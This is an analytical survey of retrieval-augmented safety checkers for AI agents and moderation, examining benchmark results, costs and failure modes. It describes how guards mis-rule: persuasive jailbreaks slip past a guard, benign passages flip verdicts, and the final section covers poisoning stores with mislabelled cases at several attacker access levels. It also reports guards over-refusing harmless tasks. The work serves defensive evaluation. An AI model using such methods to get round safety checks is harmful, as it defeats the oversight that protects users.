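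In AgentAuditor, Luo and colleagues tested cases and reasoning separately on R-Judge, again with Gemini-2.0-Flash-thinking. The last column shows the number of correct verdicts out of the benchmark's 564 records, calculated from accuracy.

| In the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No cases, direct verdict | 81.21 | 458 |
| No cases, step-by-step reasoning | 77.84 | 439 |
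| Three cases without reasoning | 83.33 | 470 |
| Three cases with reasoning | 96.10 | 542 |

Adding cases without reasoning produced 12 more correct verdicts than the model alone, and adding reasoning without cases produced 19 fewer. If the two effects simply added up, using both would have produced 7 fewer. Using both produced 84 more, so nearly all the benefit came from combining them.

The small gain from cases without reasoning is consistent with Alloula and colleagues' finding that labelled examples have little effect on most judges. The cases also had to be relevant, since randomly chosen ones helped very little. The most likely explanation is that the model applies the argument from a similar case to the new record. Without an example, step-by-step reasoning mostly produced reasons for alarm.

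The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, for the same reasons as in AgentAuditor's other comparisons. But the difference between using three cases with reasoning and three without is 72 correct verdicts, which is much larger than the differences between most of the embedding models.

Class-RAG's analyser gives its verdict first, so any reasoning it writes comes too late to change the verdict. Training on verdicts followed by reasons may still have improved the analyser, but Chen and colleagues didn't compare it with a version trained on verdicts alone. They also didn't test removing the stored explanations while keeping the labels correct, so it isn't clear how much the explanations contribute.

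## How much retrieved cases improve safety judgements

AgentAuditor's gain on R-Judge with Gemini-2.0-Flash-thinking covers only one model and one benchmark, but Luo and colleagues also tested AgentAuditor with nine other models and on a larger benchmark of their own.

### Ten models with and without cases

The larger benchmark, ASSEBench, has 2,293 agent records. In 817 of them, the danger comes from an attacker. The other 1,476, called ASSEBench-Safety, cover harm that an agent causes through its own carelessness or poor design. To collect them, Luo and colleagues ran three language models on four existing agent benchmarks, and people labelled each record safe or unsafe. AgentAuditor built a separate store from each dataset, with 24 labelled cases from R-Judge and 72 from ASSEBench-Safety. The table gives accuracy (%).

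| Model | R-Judge, alone | R-Judge, with cases | ASSEBench-Safety, alone | ASSEBench-Safety, with cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-thinking | 81.21 | 96.10 | 67.82 | 90.85 |
| QwQ-32B | 76.24 | 95.57 | 76.49 | 87.94 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.00 | 94.33 | 81.50 | 87.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.84 | 93.95 | 77.03 | 86.86 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 83.33 | 91.67 | 75.34 | 87.60 |
| GPT-4o | 68.09 | 89.36 | 69.38 | 81.78 |
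| o3-mini | 69.15 | 83.33 | 77.24 | 83.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.32 | 75.35 | 54.20 | 76.42 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 70.04 | 75.31 | 62.33 | 76.76 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | – | – | 68.77 | 84.89 |

(The paper gives two conflicting R-Judge results for Qwen-2.5-32B with cases, so the table omits them.)

Accuracy rose for all ten models, by 5 to 24 points. On ASSEBench-Safety, the two models that were most accurate without retrieved cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, gained only about 6 points each. The models all date from 2024 or early 2025. A current model that starts from a higher accuracy would have less room to improve, so these results don't reliably predict how much it would gain.

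The errors show what the cases changed. These counts for ASSEBench-Safety follow from the published scores, and those for Gemini with cases are approximate.

| Model | Unsafe records missed (of 806) | Safe records flagged (of 670) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 422 | 53 |
| Gemini with cases | 70 | 65 |
| Claude alone | 0 | 273 |
| Claude with cases | 46 | 142 |

Without the retrieved cases, Gemini was far too lenient and Claude far too strict by the standard of the people who labelled the benchmark. Adding the cases moved both models closer to that standard.

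Luo and colleagues also tested this directly by making a strict and a lenient version of ASSEBench-Safety, with the same records but different labels for the ambiguous ones. Without cases, Gemini's accuracy differed by about 15 points between the two versions. With cases from the matching version, it was about 91% on both. This is weaker evidence than it appears that a store can teach a model where to draw the line, because something other than the store, perhaps a difference in the prompts, must explain much of the change in how many records Gemini flagged. The scores imply that it flagged about 160 fewer records on the lenient version than on the strict one with cases, and about 120 fewer without them, even though the records were the same.

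AgentAuditor has an advantage in the comparison with other checkers, because its cases came from the benchmark under test. Even if the scoring leaves those cases out, the remaining records share their format and labelling standard. ShieldAgent, the fine-tuned alternative, had no cases from R-Judge, where it scored 81.38%. It scored 85.09% on ASSEBench-Safety, which was closer to its training data, since that data came from one of the benchmarks ASSEBench draws on. Five of the ten models still scored higher than ShieldAgent on ASSEBench-Safety when they had cases.

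### The comparison with human experts

Luo and colleagues describe AgentAuditor's accuracy as human-level. To test this, they asked specialists in language model safety to judge 50 random records from each of six datasets, without discussing them or searching for information. The paper's text mentions five specialists, but its figures show six. An average such as 95.67% is possible with six specialists but not five, because six people judging 50 records each give 300 verdicts, of which 287 were correct.

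| Dataset | Experts' average accuracy (%) | AgentAuditor with Gemini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 95.67 | 96.10 |
| AgentHarm | 99.33 | 99.43 |
| ASSEBench-Security | 94.33 | 93.15 |
| ASSEBench-Safety | 94.00 | 90.85 |
| AgentSecurityBench | 96.67 | 93.31 |
| AgentSafetyBench | 93.33 | 89.14 |

(The paper's own comparison prints AgentAuditor's accuracy in the column for recall. The figures here come from its main results.)

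The claim is reasonable for the first three datasets, although 50 records are too few to confirm differences this small. Each record accounts for 2 points of an expert's accuracy, and AgentAuditor's scores cover the whole datasets, not just the 50 records that the experts judged. On the other three datasets, AgentAuditor scored 3 to 4 points lower than the experts.

Accuracy here also means agreement with labels chosen by other people, who for five of the six datasets were Luo and colleagues' own annotators. An expert who disagreed with a label for a good reason was still marked wrong. The experts had some training and ten reference examples in total, while AgentAuditor had three similar, labelled cases for every record. AgentAuditor therefore had more examples of the labelling standard, and experts with the same help might have agreed with the labels more often.

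The experts also rated written reasoning for 100 records on structure, soundness and completeness. They scored AgentAuditor's reasoning higher than the models' ordinary risk analyses, and their ratings agreed well with one another. AgentAuditor's reasoning follows a fixed layout, though, so the experts could probably tell it apart from the ordinary analyses.

### Whether the cases have to be close

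A worked example can help by closely resembling the new record or by showing the model how to reason about that kind of record. Luo and colleagues varied the quality of the examples to test how much the resemblance matters. All the runs below used Gemini, and the last column gives each run's share of the full system's gain over Gemini alone.

| Records judged | Cases in the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Share of gain |
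|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | None | 81.21 | – |
| R-Judge | Random 3 | 82.80 | 11% |
| R-Judge | Ranks 4 to 6 | 91.30 | 68% |
| R-Judge | Best 3 | 96.10 | 100% |
| ASSEBench-Safety | None | 67.82 | – |
| ASSEBench-Safety | Best 3 from R-Judge | 86.10 | 79% |
| ASSEBench-Safety | Best 3 from its own store | 90.85 | 100% |
| ASSEBench-Security | None | 72.34 | – |
| ASSEBench-Security | Best 3 from R-Judge | 85.12 | 61% |
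| ASSEBench-Security | Best 3 from its own store | 93.15 | 100% |

On R-Judge, random cases kept only about a tenth of the gain, so closeness seems to be nearly everything. The fourth- to sixth-ranked cases did much better, but they were still among the 8 that the first search had picked from a store of 24. (Their published F1 of 92.74 doesn't fit an accuracy of 91.30%, because the two together would require more unsafe records than R-Judge contains. If the F1 is right, the accuracy was slightly higher.)

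Using cases from R-Judge still preserved about four fifths of the gain on ASSEBench-Safety. It is odd that cases from a different dataset help so much if random cases from the same dataset barely help.

One reason is that the system still searched the R-Judge store for the 3 best matches to each ASSEBench record, so the borrowed cases weren't random. The datasets are also related, because AgentSafetyBench, one of ASSEBench's sources, reuses excerpts from R-Judge. Some records may therefore have had quite close matches in the borrowed store, which makes this a weaker test of unfamiliar material than it appears.

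Gemini also made different kinds of errors on the two datasets. On its own on R-Judge, it missed unsafe records about as often as it flagged safe ones. Random cases made it stricter, so it missed about 30 fewer harms but raised about 21 more false alarms, which cancelled most of the benefit. On ASSEBench-Safety, 422 of its 475 errors were missed harms, so almost anything that made it stricter would have raised its accuracy.

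But strictness can't be the whole explanation. With the R-Judge cases, Gemini missed about 157 unsafe records on ASSEBench-Safety instead of 422, and it flagged about 48 safe ones, slightly fewer than before. A model that had only become more suspicious would have flagged more safe records. Either the borrowed cases or the step-by-step reasoning must have helped it distinguish unsafe records from safe ones. On R-Judge, reasoning without any cases had already reduced the missed harms. Luo and colleagues didn't test reasoning alone or random cases on ASSEBench, and those two runs would show how much of the 79% depends on retrieval.

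A borrowed store can be a useful start for an operator with no labelled records yet. With a borrowed store, Gemini was about a point more accurate than ShieldAgent on both parts of ASSEBench, but most of its clear lead came from local cases. Borrowing can also fail, as it did when Class-RAG used its original store on photo captions.

### Costs compared with fine-tuning

Luo and colleagues measured how many GPU hours it took to judge the 564 records in R-Judge. A GPU hour here is one hour on one Nvidia A100, a processor widely used for AI.

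| Checker | Labelled records | Preparation (GPU hours) | Judging (GPU hours) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B alone | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 70.04 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B with cases | 24 | 0.13 | 1.22 | 75.31 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B fine-tuned (ShieldAgent) | 4,000 | 16 | 0.36 | 81.38 |
| QwQ-32B alone | 0 | 0 | 2.72 | 76.24 |
| QwQ-32B with cases | 24 | 1.07 | 5.79 | 95.57 |

Fine-tuning improved the small model twice as much as retrieval did. Retrieval took much less compute to set up, but each judgement then used about four times as much compute as the model alone. The published total of 0.36 GPU hours for ShieldAgent leaves out the 16 hours of training. Even with training included, ShieldAgent would use less compute in total than the same model with retrieved cases after about 10,400 records, which a busy service could produce in a day.

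Labelling is probably a bigger burden than computing time, and a change of policy could mean relabelling many of ShieldAgent's 4,000 records. An operator with few labels and a capable model would probably do better with retrieval. QwQ-32B with cases was 14 points more accurate than ShieldAgent, but took about 16 times as much computing time per record. On these figures, fine-tuning looks better if the checker has to be small and fast and the labels already exist.

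Luo and colleagues note that their method depends on the model's ability to reason, which may be why Qwen-2.5-7B gained so little on R-Judge. They didn't give ShieldAgent retrieved cases, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning and retrieval work better together.

### Training a small guard to read cases

Guo, Bian and colleagues (2025) combined the two in *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection*. Their system, ADRAG, comes from Apple and checks user queries in real time. One of their examples is a request in a music app for songs like "I Deserve to Bleed". A guard that doesn't recognise the title may treat the request as a sign of self-harm, and a stored case could show that it is a song.

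ADRAG's guard is a text classifier with 395 million parameters. Guo and colleagues trained it on queries together with retrieved cases, and deliberately made some of those cases bad to train it to give the right verdict anyway. They used a language model to write misleading variants, swapped in other embedding models, accepted weaker matches and added typing errors. They then trained a smaller guard, with 149 million parameters, to reproduce the larger one's output. The smaller guard answers within about 6 milliseconds, including the search, at 300 queries a second.

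On the eight test datasets that Guo and colleagues count as outside the guard's training, the larger ADRAG model had an average F1 of 0.861 and the smaller one 0.849, compared with 0.862 for WildGuard, a larger moderation model with 7 billion parameters. Most of the ADRAG models' performance comes from fine-tuning. A model with 395 million parameters that Guo and colleagues trained without retrieval averaged 0.842, so retrieval and the hardened training together added about 0.02 to the larger model's score. The store also seems to have held items from the training portions of the test datasets, so those datasets would be less new to the whole system than to the guard alone.

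In a smaller experiment, Guo and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the parts. They trained three guards of the same size on one dataset, WildJailbreak, and tested them on six. The first three columns of figures give F1, and the last two give the share of inputs for which the search returned at least one case.

| Dataset | No cases | Cases, ordinary training | Cases, hardened training | Inputs with a case, ordinary | Inputs with a case, hardened |
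|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 0.946 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.5% | 98.9% |
| WildMix | 0.861 | 0.865 | 0.868 | 13.8% | 97.0% |
| ToxicChat | 0.638 | 0.622 | 0.689 | 14.4% | 78.6% |
| ToxiGen | 0.395 | 0.407 | 0.451 | 49.7% | 99.7% |
| Prosocial | 0.570 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 19.8% | 99.6% |
| Dynahate | 0.528 | 0.471 | 0.516 | 59.1% | 99.6% |
| Average, weighted by size | 0.557 | 0.563 | 0.600 | | |

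Guo and colleagues conclude that retrieved cases help more when the guard has been trained to withstand bad ones. That may well be true, but their experiment changed both the training and the similarity cut-off. The ordinary guard used a cut-off of 0.85 and, on most datasets, usually received no cases. The hardened guard used a cut-off of 0.6 and nearly always received some. Its higher scores could come from the training, the extra cases or both.

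Dynahate, a collection of hateful and harmless posts, best supports their view. The ordinary guard received cases more often on this dataset than on any other, and it did clearly worse than the guard without any. At the 0.85 cut-off, 71% of the retrieved cases had the opposite label to the query. Hardened training recovered most of the loss, even though the hardened guard received still more cases, but retrieval still didn't help on this dataset.

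Size also matters, since a very small guard evidently has trouble learning to use cases by itself. When Guo and colleagues gave the 149-million-parameter model the hardened training directly, it averaged 0.792 over ten benchmarks, compared with 0.821 when it learned from the larger model.

### Having the model make up its own cases

In *CARO*, Wu, Lu and Mou (2026) argue that a fixed store limits retrieval because it may not contain the best comparison for a new input. They add that a model may not know how to use a good case even when it gets one. They therefore train a model to generate its own comparisons, so that it needs no store when it is in use.

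They start with a labelled training set and proceed in four steps:

1. For each training item, a search finds the 32 most similar labelled items, and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 writes an analysis that compares the item with them.
2. If the analysis reaches the wrong verdict, the model has to reconsider. Unlike AgentAuditor, CARO doesn't reveal the right answer at this point, so the model has less opportunity to argue backwards from it.
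3. Fine-tuning teaches a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to produce such analyses from the item alone.
4. A second round of training, called direct preference optimisation, shows the model pairs of analyses and teaches it to prefer the one written with retrieved cases.

Wu and colleagues tested CARO on Chinese posts in six categories, including political content, bias and harmless text. The figures are average F1 scores multiplied by 100.

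| Method, all using Qwen2.5-7B | F1 |
|---|---|
| No training | 64.3 |
| A second model invents cases, no training | 72.9 |
| Class-RAG | 75.5 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning without comparisons | 80.0 |
| Fine-tuning on labels only | 84.2 |
| CARO after step 3, without the rechecking in step 2 | 85.5 |
| CARO after step 3 | 88.8 |
| Full CARO | 89.2 |

The headline gain of 24.9 points is over the untrained model. The gain over ordinary fine-tuning on labels is 5.0 points, most of which came from rechecking the analyses. Training on comparisons seems to work better than training on plain reasoning, with 85.5 against 80.0. But the last step raised the share of answers with an explicit comparison from 93.5% to 99.3% and added only 0.4 points, so more comparisons don't necessarily lead to better verdicts.

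The result for Class-RAG is hard to interpret. The original system fine-tunes its analyser, so one would expect a score close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, but Class-RAG scored almost nine points lower. Either the retrieved cases substantially hurt performance on this dataset, or Wu and colleagues' version had less training than the original. They also didn't test the finished CARO model with retrieved cases. This would be the most direct test of their argument, because it would show whether invented cases can replace real ones or whether a model trained this way would benefit from both. When neither model was trained for the task, invented cases gave a score of 72.9, which is little evidence that they are better than stored ones.

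CARO needs no search because it invents its cases, but it writes about 333 extra tokens for each input. It also loses much of the advantage of a case store, because nobody has checked the verdicts on the invented cases. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may produce misleading cases. If the model keeps making a bad comparison, a moderator has no stored case to correct and has to retrain the model.

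## When the nearest cases point to the wrong verdict

A moderator can correct a stored case, but only after noticing that it misleads the analyser. Cases can mislead even when nobody has tampered with them, and the remedy depends on the cause.

### Same topic, opposite verdict

Embeddings group texts mainly by topic, so the analyser can get several similar cases whose shared verdict is wrong for the new question. The harmless question about killing a Python process, for example, retrieves mostly harmful cases. A harmful question can also retrieve harmless ones.

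*Rethinking Label Consistency of In-Context Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Chen, 2025) studied this problem in ordinary text classification. *Label consistency* is the share of retrieved examples that have the new input's correct label. Two of the Python question's five nearest cases have its correct label, so its label consistency is 40%. The language models tested in the paper were more accurate when label consistency was higher. This may be partly because an input surrounded by cases with its own label is easier to classify anyway.

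To raise label consistency, they blend each embedding with an average before the search:

stored case: λv + (1 − λ)c

new input: λv + (1 − λ)m

Here v is the original embedding, c is the average embedding of all stored cases with the same label, and m is the average of the label averages. A smaller λ gives the averages more weight. When the search compares an input with a case, the blending adds a term that is larger if the input is close to the average for that case's label. This amounts to roughly guessing the input's label and favouring cases that have it.

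With λ at 0.7, the method raised average accuracy over nine tasks by 0.3 to 1.5 points on three models. On a fourth, Llama-3-8B, it gained 1.4 points, but Chen, Zhang and Chen tried ten values of λ for that model and reported the best for each task, which biases the result in the method's favour.

Their results also include a case where every retrieved example has the same label. At λ = 0 the original embeddings drop out, so every input has the same blended embedding and the search always returns eight examples of one label. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy (%).

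| Task | No examples | Eight examples, all one label | Eight nearest examples | Always giving that label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 86.3 | 68.4 | 96.0 | 49.5 |
| News topic | 70.5 | 25.4 | 93.5 | 25.0 |
| Type of question | 47.0 | 18.8 | 91.0 | 18.8 |

On the last two tasks, the model seems to have repeated the examples' label almost every time, even though it did far better with no examples. A safety analyser may copy less readily, because its instructions usually describe both verdicts. Still, a set of cases that all point to the wrong verdict could do more harm than a mixed set.

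This makes the blending method risky for safety checking. Kadadekar found that the average embeddings of safe and unsafe responses are almost the same, so the guessed label would often be wrong. The analyser would then get even more cases supporting the wrong verdict. Retrieving equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, as Class-RAG does, holds label consistency at 50% and seems safer.

Another remedy is to train the embedding model to separate texts or images that look alike but have opposite labels. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning*, did this for memes, where the same caption can be harmless over one picture and hateful over another. An existing detector, HateCLIPper, gave such pairs very similar embeddings. For each training meme, Mei and colleagues' program finds the most similar meme with the same label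 and the most similar one with the opposite label. Training then pulls the first closer and pushes the second away, along with other memes of the opposite label. It does this by reducing

loss = −log( eˢ / (eˢ + Σ eᵗ) )

where s is the similarity to the meme with the same label, and t is the similarity to each meme with the opposite label. With a single opposite meme, s = 0.6 and t = 0.9 give a loss of 0.85. If training changes these to 0.9 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.40.

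The extra training raised the accuracy of a neighbour vote from 73.3% to 78.3%, close to the 78.8% of a classifier trained on the same embeddings. HateCLIPper had already learned from the same labels through standard training, so the gain came from the training method, not from more data. When Mei and colleagues trained the embeddings on memes about COVID-19 and then searched a store of general hateful memes, the vote's accuracy was only 59.9%, compared with 50.3% without the extra training. An operator who faces a new kind of harm might therefore have to retrain the embedding model.

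*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) and *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) apply similar training to a language model's hidden activations so that the model stops refusing prompts that only look harmful. A checker that searches activations, like kNNGuard, could in principle use a model trained this way, though neither method is designed for retrieval.

An operator can also store the distinction itself without changing the embeddings, as Membrane does with its paired conditions for blocking and allowing. On AgentHarm, these conditions prevented many false alarms but also let some harmful tasks through. When Choi and colleagues removed them, the guard refused 20.5% of harmless tasks, up from 6.3%, and allowed 19.4% of harmful ones, down from 25.9%. On HarmBench, removing them made the guard slightly worse on both measures.

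Choi and colleagues argue that a guard refuses too much when its store has no harmless cases. Their agent tests support this, since two such guards, GuardAgent and AGrail, refused between 28% and 53% of harmless tasks. But such a store doesn't always cause false alarms. On HarmBench, Retrieval-Augmented Defense refused only 3% to 4% of harmless requests, about the same as Membrane, even though Choi and colleagues say its store also lacks harmless cases.

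### Nothing relevant in the store

When the store has no relevant cases, the analyser still gets k cases in the same format as good matches, and may treat them as precedents. This may explain the error with Class-RAG's photo caption of a clock tower.

Irrelevant examples don't always hurt. In Chen, Zhang and Chen's tests, eight randomly chosen examples raised Llama-3-8B's average accuracy from 59.8% to 73.4%, probably because they showed the model what the task was. A safety analyser usually has instructions that explain its task, so it has less to gain from such examples. With AgentAuditor, random cases barely improved accuracy, and with Class-RAG, poor matches gave worse results than no examples at all.

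Choi and colleagues measured a less extreme gap in coverage. They filled Membrane's store using five kinds of jailbreak and tested it on a sixth. PAP, which rewrites a harmful request in persuasive language, was the hardest to catch. The guard allowed 46.6% of these requests on HarmBench and 73.9% on AgentHarm. The researchers then let the system learn from the new attack as requests arrived. It always judged a request before learning from it. By the end, the guard was allowing 27.0% on HarmBench and 34.5% on AgentHarm.

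Learning also raised the guard's refusal rate on harmless requests from 2.5% to 5.4% on HarmBench and from 5.1% to 17.0% on AgentHarm. Live use would probably be harder, because the test supplied a matching harmless request for every harmful one. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed system would have to create these matches itself.

Until the store has suitable cases, a similarity cut-off or a relevance critic can keep poor matches out of the prompt. An operator can choose the cut-off by judging a labelled sample twice, with and without retrieved cases, and sorting the results by the similarity of the best match. The cut-off should be the similarity below which the cases no longer improve the verdicts. Inputs that fall below it are the most worth labelling next, because the store has few cases like them.

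### Wrong labels

A close and relevant case can still have the wrong verdict and an explanation supporting it. Luo and colleagues tested how much this matters by reversing the labels on a random subset of AgentAuditor's 24 stored R-Judge cases. For comparison, Gemini alone was 81.21% accurate. The two middle columns below show how often wrong labels would appear if the search drew three of the 24 cases at random.

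| Wrong labels in the store | At least one of three wrong | At least two of three wrong | AgentAuditor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 96.10% |
| 6 | 60% | 14% | 83.33% |
| 8 | 72% | 25% | Slightly above 81.21% |
| 12 | 89% | 50% | Below 81.21% |

For the second row, there are 2,024 ways to choose three cases from 24, and 816 of them contain only the 18 correctly labelled cases. The chance of avoiding every wrong label is therefore 816/2,024, or 40%, so 60% of judgements include at least one wrong label.

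Although a real search doesn't draw at random, random draws seem to approximate it well here. In a separate test, Luo and colleagues planted 8 bad cases among the 24 and found an average of 0.96 bad cases among the three retrieved, where random draws would give 1.

The AgentAuditor paper describes the system as having "excellent robustness" to wrong labels, which seems generous. With a quarter of the labels wrong, AgentAuditor lost 72 of the 84 correct verdicts it had gained over Gemini alone. If judgements without a wrong case were still 96.10% accurate, the 60% with at least one wrong case must have been only about 75% accurate, which is worse than Gemini without cases. One wrong case in three may therefore more than cancel the benefit of the other two.

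The kinds of error changed too. These counts follow from the published scores.

| Cases in the prompt | Safe records flagged (of 266) | Unsafe records missed (of 298) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 52 |
| Three, from a store with correct labels | 11 | 11 |
| Three, from a store with 6 wrong labels | 70 | 24 |

Even with 6 wrong labels in its store, AgentAuditor missed fewer than half as many unsafe records as Gemini alone, but it raised more false alarms. An operator who cares mainly about missed harm might still prefer it to Gemini alone.

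The exact thresholds are less reliable. The first 6 wrong labels reduced the number of correct verdicts by 72, while the next 2 reduced it by fewer than 12. This uneven decline suggests that the effect depends a good deal on which labels are wrong, so another random choice of 6 might have given quite a different result.

A neighbour vote resists random errors better than one might expect. Suppose each of three neighbours has a 25% chance of a wrong label, independently of the others, and would otherwise have the right verdict for the input. The vote fails if two or all three are wrong:

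3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 0.156

The vote is therefore wrong about 16% of the time, compared with 25% for copying a single neighbour. (The table's 14% is slightly lower because drawing one wrong case from a store of 24 leaves fewer wrong cases to draw.) This improvement depends on the errors being independent. People tend to disagree about the same borderline material, so real errors are likely to cluster there, and a borderline input may retrieve several of them.

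An operator can look for wrong labels by removing each stored case in turn and judging it with the help of the others. In 1972 Dennis Wilson proposed a version of this for neighbour votes that deletes every item whose label disagrees with most of its neighbours. Automatic deletion would be a mistake in a safety store, because it would also remove correct cases that mark a fine distinction, such as a harmless question surrounded by harmful ones. It makes more sense to have a second person review the disagreements. In a store as small as AgentAuditor's, that person can check every case.

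### Near-duplicates

Suppose that, after an outbreak of malicious software, moderators store three slightly reworded copies of the question about a co-worker's antivirus program. With k = 3, the question about the Python process now retrieves all three. The analyser receives three apparent precedents for "unsafe", but all three repeat one past judgement. If that judgement has a 25% chance of being wrong, so does the vote, and taking a majority no longer reduces the risk of error. Balanced retrieval only partly helps, since copies can still fill all the places for one label.

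The simplest remedy is to merge copies when they enter the store. If moderators gave the copies different verdicts, a person should resolve the conflict first. Membrane rejects new cells that are too similar to existing ones, but Choi and colleagues measured the effect of removing other parts, not this check.

The search can also penalise repetition. Maximal marginal relevance, a method that Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein introduced in 1998 for choosing documents, picks cases one at a time by the score

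w × (similarity to the input) − (1 − w) × (highest similarity to a case already picked)

Suppose w is 0.7 and the search has already picked the original antivirus question. A copy has a similarity of 0.85 to the input and 0.97 to the original, so it scores 0.30. The harmless question about a frozen Java program has similarities of 0.84 and 0.70 and scores 0.38, so the search picks it next and the analyser gets evidence for both verdicts.

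Too much variety among the retrieved cases can push out good matches. Chen, Zhang and Chen tested Llama-3-8B with a method that favours varied sets of examples, based on determinantal point processes. It averaged 76.5% over the nine tasks, compared with 79.8% for the nearest examples. Those datasets may contain few near-copies, so variety could still help where copies are common. Even so, removing copies from the store seems a better first step than changing how the search ranks cases.

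### Verdicts from an older policy or another setting

A correct verdict can be out of date by the time the analyser uses it. Turning off the air conditioning on request is safe in July, but a case that records only the request and the verdict could support the same answer in freezing weather. Policy changes can also make stored verdicts out of date, and the explanations in those cases still follow the old rule.

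The scores that Luo and colleagues published for the strict and lenient versions of ASSEBench-Safety imply that 835 of the 1,476 records are unsafe by the strict standard and 575 by the lenient one. At least 260 verdicts, or 18%, therefore depend on the standard. If an operator moved from the strict standard to the lenient one without relabelling, a similar share of the verdicts in a representative store would be out of date.

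The outdated verdicts could do more damage than an 18% rate of random errors, because they would all be on ambiguous records and err in the same direction. An ambiguous input could retrieve three of them, while a clear-cut one might retrieve none. Luo and colleagues tested each version with a store built from that version, so their results don't show how accurate AgentAuditor would be with an outdated store. Testing the lenient version with the strict store would measure this directly.

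Each entry should therefore include the date, the policy version, the product, and any circumstances the verdict depends on. The search can then exclude cases from the wrong policy or product before it ranks the rest. When a rule changes, a moderator can write a few examples of what it now allows or forbids, search the store for similar cases, and judge those again. If a verdict changes, its explanation also needs rewriting, or the analyser will receive the new verdict with an argument for the old one.

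Membrane makes corrections more automatically. After each pair of harmful and harmless requests, a language model decides whether to create, update or delete a cell, depending partly on whether the guard made a mistake. This could remove outdated conditions, but only if whoever reviews the guard's decisions applies the new policy, because a reviewer who still followed the old rule would confirm the old cells.

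### Text that shifts the verdict by itself

Adding text to a guardrail's prompt can change its verdict even if the text has no label. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested five language models as guardrails: three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's GPT-oss models. They collected 6,795 harmful questions and used a keyword search to find five related passages from Wikipedia for each. Each guardrail judged the question twice, alone and with the passages. The *flip rate* is the share of verdicts that changed:

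flip rate = changed verdicts / all pairs of verdicts

The passages were ordinary encyclopaedia text and didn't make the questions any less harmful, so an ideal guardrail would have a flip rate of 0. The actual rates ranged from 3% to 24% and averaged 10.9%. On average, 72% of the flips went from a correct verdict to a wrong one, meaning the guardrail passed a harmful question it had previously caught. She and colleagues set the models to give their most probable answer each time, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain many of the flips.

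They also had the guardrails judge about 54,000 responses that eight language models wrote to these questions. Each guardrail judged the same response with and without the passages added to the question. Adding the passages flipped the verdict 8.4% of the time on average. They checked 150 of the flips by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

One passage was enough to cause most of the flips, and further passages added few. For GPT-oss-20B, the weakest model at judging responses, the flip rate was 12.4% with one passage and 15.5% with eight. Random passages caused fewer flips than related ones in most comparisons, but more when Llama Guard 4 judged questions.

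She and her colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 harmless questions that sound harmful, and about 14% of the verdicts changed. This time only a third of the changes were for the worse, and false alarms fell overall. Encyclopaedia text seems to push guardrails towards "safe", which makes them more accurate on harmless questions but less accurate on harmful ones.

Two simple remedies did little. Setting GPT-oss-120B to reason for longer lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 points on responses. A prompt telling the guardrails to ignore the passages reduced flips for three of the five models on questions and for all five on responses. But on questions, four of the five models had a larger share of flips for the worse with this prompt.

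These figures don't transfer directly to checkers that retrieve past cases, because the Wikipedia passages had no verdicts or explanations and appeared inside the user's message, which the guardrail had to judge. Reference cases normally appear separately, as examples. The direction of the effect may also differ, since the passages made guardrails more lenient, whereas random cases made AgentAuditor's model stricter, perhaps because those cases included descriptions of risks and reasoning about them.

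Still, the study suggests a useful test for any retrieval-guided checker. An operator can run the checker on the same inputs with no cases, with random cases and with the nearest cases. The number of verdicts that change between the first two runs shows how much the checker depends on having any cases in the prompt, and the number that change between the last two shows how much it depends on which cases they are. Counting the changes doesn't require labelled inputs, but a person has to review a sample of the changed verdicts to see whether they improved.

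## Deliberate tampering with the stored cases

Fast updates to the store also help an attacker, because a misleading case takes effect within minutes. Anyone who can add, alter or delete cases can influence later verdicts without changing the analyser's weights. Researchers call the deliberate planting of misleading cases *poisoning*. Companies usually test a retrained model before releasing it, but an operator who updates a store several times a day may test none of the updates.

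Attackers can sometimes tamper with the stored cases without breaking into the system, because some stores take in public datasets, user reports or prompts that the checker itself collected, and outsiders can influence all of these. The damage can also be hard to notice, since only inputs close to a planted case retrieve it and the checker's overall accuracy may barely change.

### AgentAuditor's tests

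Luo and colleagues tested AgentAuditor on R-Judge against attackers with three levels of access, again with Gemini-2.0-Flash-thinking as the judge. At the first level, the attacker adds mislabelled records to the source data before clustering picks the 24 cases for the store. At the second, the attacker puts cases with wrong verdicts and misleading reasoning directly into the store. At the third, the attacker forges one of the three cases in the judge's prompt. The last column below gives the share of AgentAuditor's gain over the judge alone that remained under attack.

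| Bad cases | Average number among the three retrieved | Accuracy (%) | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 96.10 | 100% |
| 6 of 564 source records (1.1%) | 0 | 96.15 | 100% |
| 56 of 564 source records (9.9%) | 0.19 | 91.79 | 71% |
| 2 of 24 stored cases | 0.23 | 89.36 | 55% |
| 8 of 24 stored cases | 0.96 | 82.80 | 11% |
| 1 of the 3 cases in the prompt | 1.00 | 82.72 | 10% |
| Judge alone, without cases | – | 81.21 | 0% |

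Luo and colleagues correctly stress that every result is better than the judge alone. But the store added 14.9 points of accuracy, and one bad case in three removed 13.4 of them, or about nine tenths. The remaining 1.5 points amount to 8 or 9 records out of 564, which could easily be chance. An operator in that position would be using longer prompts and maintaining a store for almost no gain in accuracy.

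The accuracy and F1 with eight bad cases match, to two decimal places, those of an earlier run with three randomly chosen sound cases. This may be a coincidence or a copying error. The third-level result leads to the same conclusion without the eight-case result.

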